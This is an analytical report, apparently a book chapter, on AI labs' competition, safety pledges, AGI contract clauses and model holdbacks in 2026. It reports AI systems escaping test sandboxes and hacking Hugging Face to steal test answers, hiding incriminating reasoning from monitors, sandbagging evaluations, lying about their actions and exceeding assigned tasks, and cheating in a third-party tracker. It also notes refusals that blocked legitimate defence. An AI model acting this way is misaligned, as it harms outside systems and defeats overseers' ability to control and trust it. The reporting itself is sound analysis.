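On the other hand, a company that never reacts to its rivals gives them no reason to behave well. A clause about rivals could discourage cheating, much as the threat of retaliation does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. This would work only if rivals could see each other's safeguards and the company restored its own when the rival did. The conditions in OpenAI's provision help mainly by making it more likely that rivals can see each other's safeguards.

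### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares developers' safety practices more broadly. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, publishes the index about twice a year. The fourth edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies.

The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as outside testing, protection for whistleblowers and the quality of safety frameworks. They used public documents and news reports up to 3 June, as well as answers to a 35-question survey. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, using the American scale from A to F. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades to get each company's overall grade.

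| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Plans for extreme risks | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C− | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | F | D− | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D− | F | No |
| xAI | F | D− | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F | No |
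| Mistral | F | F | F | F | No |

Since the previous edition, in late 2025, OpenAI's grade has fallen from C+ to C, although it had the highest score for risk assessment before rounding. Meta's grade has risen from D to D+, and xAI's has fallen from D to F. No company did well on plans for extreme risks.

The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and that some cited competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. Russell wrote that companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". This overstates OpenAI's 2025 provision, which forbids a change that would meaningfully raise the overall risk, although OpenAI itself judges whether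 a change would do so. The index's reviewers wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews test results.

The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little, and that it can't check what companies report about themselves. Each expert decided how much each indicator counted within an area, and not all of the experts graded every area. A different panel could have given different grades, especially for companies as close as Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 points apart.

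Two indicators also reflect the institute's own activities. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. A company could reasonably reject the ban and still test its models well. There are 35 other indicators, so these two probably have little effect on the overall ranking.

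None of the index's 37 indicators measures how much a company spends on its own safety research, so the index is better evidence of what companies promise and publish than of how they divide their resources. Its ranking fits one part of Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams that are behind take more risks. The top three companies compete for the best AI model, and those with failing grades are mostly further back. But the top three are also large and closely watched, and several of the others work under Chinese rules that rely less on published frameworks.

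### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Rules and budgets also depend on staff who will object when a company ignores them. On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A week later, the three published an open letter to several of the company's oversight groups, including the Safety and Security Committee, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

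OpenAI answered the next day that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not describe the information or say which policies the researchers had broken.

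The researchers deny that they mishandled anything. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems that July. He said talking to METR was his job and he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The letter said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

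The two accounts don't fully contradict each other. An employee whose job is to talk to METR can send it something the company has forbidden, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. An outsider would need to see the messages, the policy and how OpenAI had treated similar cases to choose between the accounts. OpenAI may have legal reasons not to publish personnel records, but it could let an independent reviewer read them.

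Competition may have made the conflict more likely, because outside evaluators learn secrets that a company wants to keep from its rivals, though neither account shows that a rival's product led to the dismissals. Balesni's work was even more sensitive because it involved sharing material with other companies. If employees can't tell how much they may share, the safest choice for their careers is to share less.

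The researchers wrote that this was already happening, and that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal at OpenAI until the previous week. They urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work there.

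## The word AGI in contracts, launches and share offerings

For years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave it a financial reason to say that it had reached AGI, until the two companies removed that reason in April 2026. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought AGI had arrived. Eight days later, Sam Altman said the company would not sell shares to the public that year. Any financial motive for Brockman's claim would therefore have to come from something other than the Microsoft contract.

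### What Microsoft stood to lose

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes an accompanying clause that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The clause suited OpenAI's stated mission of building AGI that benefits everyone, since no single company would have held the rights to it.

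It also gave OpenAI power in negotiations. OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare it too early. Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI and could have lost the technology because of how its partner interpreted a vague word.

In December 2024, The Information reported that an agreement from the previous year had added a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* noted that OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029.

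This protected Microsoft fairly well, because Microsoft would have lost its rights only once OpenAI's technology could earn enough to pay OpenAI's early investors in full. But the word "ability" was open to dispute, since OpenAI could have relied on a forecast long before anyone received $100 billion. The test also made AGI depend on competition. Suppose an OpenAI model could do most office work, but three rivals sold equally good models for little more than the cost of running them. OpenAI might never have been able to earn $100 billion from its model, so the model would not have counted as AGI under the contract.

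### How the clause ended

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft (2025) did not name the panel's members or explain how the companies would choose them. Microsoft also secured rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any built after AGI, so it no longer risked losing the technology. It would still have lost money and its exclusive position if the panel had verified a declaration.

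| | Terms from October 2025 | Terms from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032 | Through 2032 |
| Whether Microsoft's rights are exclusive | Yes, until AGI | No |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

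OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If OpenAI took in $40 billion a year, Microsoft would receive $8 billion. Under the October terms, a panel verdict that came a year earlier could have saved OpenAI up to $8 billion. Microsoft would have recovered roughly $2 billion of that through its stake of about 27% in OpenAI, so the verdict would have cost it about $6 billion.

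On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for confirming it had not changed. They changed the contract two months later, and Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Decoder both concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

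In April, OpenAI negotiated the freedom to sell all its products through any cloud company, which it could previously have gained by reaching AGI. In return, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue and no longer had to worry about when OpenAI would declare AGI. By the time Brockman spoke in September, declaring AGI would not have reduced OpenAI's payments to Microsoft.

### Amazon's undisclosed milestone

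Another contract may still link money to AGI. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion due by the end of March and $35 billion later. While the companies were negotiating, The Information reported that the second payment could depend on OpenAI reaching an AGI milestone or pursuing an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. The Standard's *Amazon’s US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* carried the report, which Reuters could not immediately confirm.

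GeekWire examined the final terms in filings with the American securities regulator. Amazon can buy the remaining shares at any time, but it must buy them if OpenAI files for an IPO, or within five business days of a "Mandatory Funding Event". The definition of that event is blacked out in the public version of the contract. The commitment expires at the end of 2028.

Altman told the broadcaster CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that the Amazon deal contained no AGI clause, but Altman ruled out only deals that AGI would end, like Microsoft's, and not deals in which reaching AGI brings in money.

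If the hidden milestone is AGI, a declaration could bring OpenAI $35 billion from Amazon within days, in exchange for shares. The filing gives the amount to the cent, which suggests that the companies fixed the price in February, when investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new investment. If OpenAI's value has risen since, another investor might pay more. Forcing Amazon to buy would help OpenAI most if it needed cash quickly.

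### What Brockman said about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, after holding it back for extra safety tests. The company presented the model mainly as an agent that operates software. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) describes a video in which Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court.

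Franzen reported that Brockman told reporters people had been "very painstakingly" building connectors between AI and software. An agent that uses the screen the way a person would needs fewer connectors. If this works reliably, businesses could also switch agent platforms more easily, since they would have fewer connectors to rebuild.

His remarks about AGI were much more guarded than his closing line, "Welcome to the AGI era". In a New Stack report that Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that its era had begun. He thought people might look back in a few years and say that AGI had arrived with this model. When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

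He then said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Horne (2026) noted in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that the company was not officially calling the model AGI. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses the term only in the names of benchmarks.

Many readers would have missed the distinction. Constantin (2026) quoted Brockman as leaving it "up to the reader to decide", but the headline, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, omitted this. Franzen attributed the view to the company as a whole. OpenAI therefore got much of the publicity of declaring AGI without having to defend the claim.

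Altman had been casting doubt on the term for more than a year. In the summer of 2025 he called AGI "not a super-useful term" (Fortune, 2025). He later said on a podcast that "we never defined that" and suggested that AGI might already have gone by unnoticed, according to Windows Central. *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), an AI-written blog post that lists the *Guardian* among its sources, reports that he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" a few days before the launch. He and Brockman may agree about what Astra can do and disagree only about whether the word is useful.

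Anthropic, Meta and Google also announced updates to their leading models that week. Launches are now so frequent that this overlap is weak evidence that one company was reacting to another. But a crowded week gives a company good reason to look for a phrase that stands out. Siegler predicted that every headline would use Brockman's closing line, and he saw no downside for OpenAI in treating AGI as a marketing term. He also thought the claim was flippant and would add to the public backlash against AI.

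### The evidence that Astra is AGI

The result that drew the most attention was a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. OpenAI's table compared this with 7.8% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models had used different harnesses.

With the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it selects. Astra's 99.9% came from a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that 62.7% against 7.8% was the fair comparison and that the site's own launch coverage had used the wrong one.

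The 99.9% score is still meaningful, because a person playing one of these games remembers earlier attempts, and a test that discards some of a model's reasoning may underestimate the model. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. But ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

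Astra's lead was less clear on other tests that OpenAI published.

| Test | Astra | Best other model in OpenAI's table |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard mathematics | 97.6% | Claude Fable 5, 90.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam, computer use | 59.3% | Claude Opus 5, 55.5% |
| AutomationBench, professional tasks | 41.4% | Claude Fable 5.1, 31.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam with tools, expert questions | 57.2% | Claude Fable 5.1, 65.0% |
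| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combination of tests | 61.2 | Claude Fable 5.1, 65.7 |

If Astra is AGI because of its general ability, Claude Fable 5.1 would seem to be AGI too, since it scored higher on the broadest measure in the table. TechSpot also noted that not every result suggested AGI had arrived.

The mathematics is stronger evidence of exceptional ability. Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie no more than 186 apart. The best previous limit was 240, which a human mathematician had recently lowered from 246. But being good at mathematics doesn't guarantee being good at other work, such as accounting, and OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at most economically valuable work.

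OpenAI has its own benchmark for that, called GDPval. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reports that the launch materials did not include it. OpenAI may have had an innocent reason, such as the test having become too easy to separate the best models, but it left out the result closest to its own definition of AGI.

Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench does not disprove Brockman's claim either. Test designers choose hard tasks, and OpenAI gave no human score for comparison. An employer would want to know how often Astra and a trained employee each finish an ordinary week's work without a serious mistake. The charter doesn't exclude physical work. Astra can prepare a builder's invoices but can't lay bricks, so whether it outperforms people at "most" valuable work depends partly on how much of that work is done on a computer.

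### OpenAI postpones its share offering

Altman explained the IPO's postponement in an interview with *Fortune* on 11 September, saying that "given everything happening with safety" it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that he ruled out 2026 and said OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) quotes him as saying he was happy to do the necessary safety work "as a private company".

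This argument has some merit. Shareholders in a listed company see its price every day, and a chief executive who delays a model can expect them to complain. But safety was probably not the only reason. The *New York Times* had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards a 2027 offering, several weeks before the company disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Ma notes that a main consideration then was SpaceX's offering, after which SpaceX's shares rose and then fell sharply. OpenAI would need confident buyers for an offering that could value it at $1 trillion.

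In *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, Garfinkle (2026) accepted that the safety fears were valid but wondered whether executives found it easier to talk about an apocalyptic future than about present concerns. Investors had put more than $180 billion into OpenAI and would now wait longer for a chance to sell their shares.

### Anthropic goes ahead

Berkowitz and Phifer thought Altman's decision put pressure on Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for slower AI development. Anthropic went public anyway, offering 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November, or about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The two companies had expressed similar worries about safety but made opposite decisions within about two months. Anthropic's stronger finances may explain part of the difference.

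Anthropic's filings show that competition and safety can both become risks for shareholders. A better model from a rival could hurt the company quickly, because the customers who bring in most of its revenue can leave at short notice while its computing bills are largely fixed.

Anthropic said in an amended filing on 10 November that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It based this on what it expected from future models and said it had not yet observed the full effect in current ones. It has also warned that an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

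Shareholders could lose money if Anthropic slows down and customers leave, or if it hurries and regulators step in. A misleading prospectus exposes a company to lawsuits from investors, unlike a remark at a press briefing. OpenAI will face the same legal risk when it goes public, so its lawyers will have to define AGI if it wants to tell investors that it has built it.

### Did Brockman make the claim for money?

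There are some good reasons to suspect that he did. OpenAI depends on investors, who need to believe in enormous future profits to value a loss-making company at $1 trillion. AGI is a simple way to explain where those profits might come from. The claim also drew attention to Astra, an expensive product at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. That is five times the price of Claude Sonnet 5, so a 200-step job that costs $22 on Sonnet 5 would cost $110 on Astra. Brockman argued that customers should look at the price per completed task, which makes sense only if they believe the model will complete the task.

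The evidence against a direct financial motive is stronger. Declaring AGI could have saved OpenAI billions of dollars under the October 2025 terms, but the company did not do so while those terms applied. It gave up that possible gain in April. In September it avoided an official declaration, which a contract would most likely require, and its chief executive kept disparaging the term AGI. If OpenAI had wanted to use the claim to sell shares at a higher price, it probably would not have postponed the sale eight days later.

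Brockman may have meant what he said. He has worked towards AGI for more than a decade, and Astra solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve. He could also have believed the claim and known it would make good publicity. Publicity is the most likely commercial motive, because it doesn't depend on a contract and it explains why he ended a careful set of answers with a slogan.

The Amazon contract is the main reason for doubt. Several documents could settle the matter:

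- The full text of the Amazon agreement would show whether the hidden milestone is AGI. If it is a revenue target or a date, this motive disappears.
- Any notice OpenAI sent to Amazon after 3 September would show whether it tried to collect the $35 billion. Amazon's accounts may reveal a payment, but since Amazon can buy the shares at any time, a payment alone would not reveal the reason.
- Drafts of Brockman's remarks, and messages about them, would show whether he planned the line with the staff who deal with investors.
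- OpenAI's presentations to investors from that autumn would show whether it used the claim to raise money.

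## Models held back in 2026: Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra

In April 2026, Anthropic kept its best model, Claude Mythos, from the public. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra for several weeks before launching it with talk of an "AGI era", and in late September it decided not to release Astra's first successor. These decisions don't fit the claim that competition makes companies launch as soon as they can, though both companies had other reasons to wait. An unreleased model can also do harm inside the company that built it.

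### Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations. Willison (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* that the general-purpose model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It was also much better than Claude Opus 4.6 at other work. According to the AI vendor WaveSpeed, Mythos scored 93.9% on a programming test, compared with 80.8% for Opus 4.6, and 97.6% on problems from the American mathematical olympiad, compared with 42.3%. Anthropic could have sold the model to many customers for work unrelated to security.

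Anthropic feared that attackers would use Claude Mythos before software makers had tested their own products with it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). It therefore set up Project Glasswing, whose partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic provided $100 million in usage credits, according to mythos.one, a personal website about the model.

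Attackers and defenders can use the same model, so it matters who gets it first. A browser maker that finds a flaw before anyone else does can send out a fix before an attack exists. Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary.

Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but wanted users to eventually "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale". On 9 June, 63 days after the announcement, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. When a request looks dangerous, Fable 5 passes it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Trusted partners can use Mythos 5, which lacks some of these safeguards.

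Security researchers often give a company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, so 63 days was a fairly short head start. The safeguards on Fable 5 extended that head start by keeping the most dangerous abilities from ordinary users, while still letting Anthropic sell the model for everything else.

Such safeguards can get in the way of legitimate work. In November, OpenAI, a competitor with an obvious interest in mentioning it, pointed out that a later model's results on a test of professional tasks excluded nine that had used a fallback model. The model was Claude Fable 5.2, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

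### Whether a restricted release is also advertising

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors that the model is powerful. Kobie (2026) notes in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that OpenAI withheld an early GPT model in 2019 for similar reasons and later released ChatGPT.

Project Glasswing also introduced Mythos Preview to some of the world's largest buyers of AI. The model reportedly cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 200-step job that costs $22 on Claude Sonnet 5 would cost $275, and $100 million in credits would pay for about 360,000 such jobs. A security team that got used to the model through the project might well pay for it later.

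In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on whether Anthropic had exaggerated the danger in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, meaning to turn them into working attacks, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The ability to exploit flaws was a better reason for caution than the thousands of flaws discovered, although the discoveries made more striking publicity.

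If the trend continued, other models would reach the same level around November. The restriction could therefore give defenders a head start of some months, but it could not keep the ability from attackers permanently.

The announcement was probably both good advertising and a reasonable precaution. Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model for nine weeks, which a company interested only in publicity would have been reluctant to do. But it may have given up less than it seems. The model's reported price was two and a half times that of the later Claude Fable 5.1, so it may have been expensive to run, and Anthropic might have struggled to serve it to everyone in April anyway.

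### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had reduced their usual refusals to measure their full ability. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to steal the test answers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July and called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident".

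Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the attack a week after it happened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems.

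Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. Three Claude models were involved, including Mythos 5, according to *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026).

OpenAI had skimped on supervision before the breach, although no launch date obviously caused the breach. It later explained that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. The wider monitoring it then introduced adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. A company short of chips and under pressure from rivals has a reason to avoid using that extra computing power, but OpenAI did not give this as the reason for the gaps in anything it published.

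### The August slowdown

After the breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its training environments.

Astra had not taken part in the attack, but it soon raised a concern of its own. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if it can do either of two things without human help:

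- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks on them
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal

OpenAI had rated every earlier model "High" or lower. With Astra, it paused any internal work that did not meet stricter security rules and promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay, which implies that the government did not order it (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

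Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay perhaps the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. In April, Anthropic had restricted who could use Claude Mythos, a finished model, whereas OpenAI also slowed the development of Astra, which was unfinished.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, said that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

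OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons for the delay. Its framework required stronger safeguards for a Critical model, and the company had just shown that it could not reliably contain its existing models. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks. Another breach would also have been very damaging commercially.

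Muncaster wrote that most experts welcomed the slowdown, but two of the three people quoted in the article had strong reservations. Nick Mo, who runs Ridge Security, argued that models anyone can download already had similar abilities, so limits mainly hurt legitimate customers. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security wanted outside oversight. He said the AI companies had warned everyone else about safeguards more than a year earlier without putting enough in place themselves.

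### Astra's limited release

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. OpenAI launched it two days later, first to organisations in its Daybreak security programme. Only a small group of testers, including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, got access to its full hacking abilities. OpenAI declined to name the companies.

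OpenAI published several results to show that the extra weeks had been useful.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden hacking requests designed to get around its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard test task | 56% | 0% |
| Flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many |

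The share of forbidden requests that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, but an attacker can try more than once. If each of ten requests had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. OpenAI also uses filters outside the model to catch some of these requests.

The zero in the table comes from a test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face breach to look for the same kind of behaviour. On 9 September the company updated the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

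Although Astra behaved better in tests than its predecessor, it was harder to supervise. Developers look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in this reasoning. When testers told it to do badly on purpose in an evaluation, it could do so without being caught. In response, OpenAI added automatic monitoring wherever customers let the model use tools.

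Strict safeguards can also hurt defenders. Anthropic's models refused to help Hugging Face fight off OpenAI's agents. The company had to use an open Chinese model instead, Forlini reports. OpenAI warned that Astra might also block some legitimate security work.

According to Forlini, OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, and only approved organisations can get the strongest version. OpenAI could therefore earn money from the ability it was withholding from the public, though that doesn't make the restriction insincere.

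### OpenAI drops GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September it announced that it would not.

*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was better at working without help, but did not always follow instructions and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. Kobie adds that it was more deceptive than earlier versions and did not tell people about some of the things it had or hadn't done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

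Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its task and stopping it from being lazy when it "hits friction". Suppose an agent has to update a customer's record and finds the file locked. A lazy agent gives up, while an overly persistent one might use a colleague's password. Customers will pay more for an agent that keeps trying, even though its persistence can make it dangerous.

This is stronger evidence against a simple account of racing than the Astra delay, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch over the model's behaviour, not just its hacking ability. But the company was under unusual pressure. It had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without permission, and Brockman was due at a White House meeting on AI the next day. Releasing a model known to exceed its instructions would have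 been hard to defend.

OpenAI could also skip this version without losing much, because GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old and the company had launched two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, on 22 September. It later sold GPT-6.1 Sol as well, having dropped only the most powerful model in its range.

### What the delays cost

| Model held back | From | Until | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April: restricted access announced | 9 June: Claude Fable 5 released | 63 |
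| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August: slowdown announced | 3 September: first customers get access | 27 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September: release dropped | 17 November: GPT-6.2 Astra released | 50 |

The table understates Astra's delay if the two-week training pause in July and August also pushed back its launch. A spokesperson told Forlini only that Astra was late by "a certain number of weeks". The table overstates the wait for GPT-6.1 Astra, since that model would not have come out until some time in October. Customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a better Astra than they would have under the original plan.

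Rivals kept launching models in the meantime. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, the month Anthropic restricted Mythos. Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.1 generally available on 1 September, two days before Astra's launch, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. Horne wrote that week that OpenAI's pace of releases had fallen behind its rivals'. Gan's model predicts roughly this pattern when one company slows down alone, though the rivals had probably planned these launches long before.

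There is little sign that either company lost many customers by waiting. Anthropic's revenue grew very quickly while Mythos was restricted. The prospectus figures that Kahn and Tully reported imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. Fable 5 was on sale for only the last three weeks of that period. Anthropic might have earned more with Mythos on general sale, but its existing products were good enough to attract buyers.

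OpenAI has described how the delay hurt its research but not how it affected sales. According to *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026), the company told reporters on launch day that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, so it evidently did not think the delay had left it behind. Because businesses that pay by use can return as quickly as they leave, a delay of a few weeks should cost a company mostly the extra sales it would have made in those weeks, unless customers build agents on a rival's platform in the meantime.

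After waiting for the next Astra, customers got GPT-6.2 Astra at token prices 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI said the new model scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. It also had stricter limits on hacking, which could hinder some security testing, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026).

These cases count against Tan's prediction that danger won't delay deployment, because both companies held back valuable models despite having close rivals. They are weaker evidence about longer delays, since nobody has yet shown that a leading developer would wait a year while a rival sold something better.

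### Gray Swan's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

In early December, the security firm Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra did best, as one would hope after OpenAI dropped its predecessor for bad behaviour. But the result doesn't show that the extra time caused the improvement. Gray Swan would need to run GPT-6.1 Astra through the same scenarios to show that. OpenAI could also have changed its training methods for other reasons, or the model may have recognised the test.

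One of Google's models cheats almost eight times as often as another, so a company's general attitude to safety can't explain the whole ranking. The differences suggest that capable models don't inevitably cheat. Buyers could use such figures to reward developers that reduce cheating, provided the test scenarios resemble the work they want done.

### Moonshot removes hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

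Anthropic and OpenAI can restrict a model after training because customers reach it through the companies' own servers. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses this control, because anyone can run the model without its filters or retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the developer can't withdraw the weights.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to deal with the problem earlier, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

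Moonshot therefore gave up some ability for safety but still released a model far better at hacking than its last one. A model that is good at programming can work out much about attacks without having read about them, which may be why the score fell so little. An attacker could also train the missing material back in, though that takes more effort than removing a refusal.

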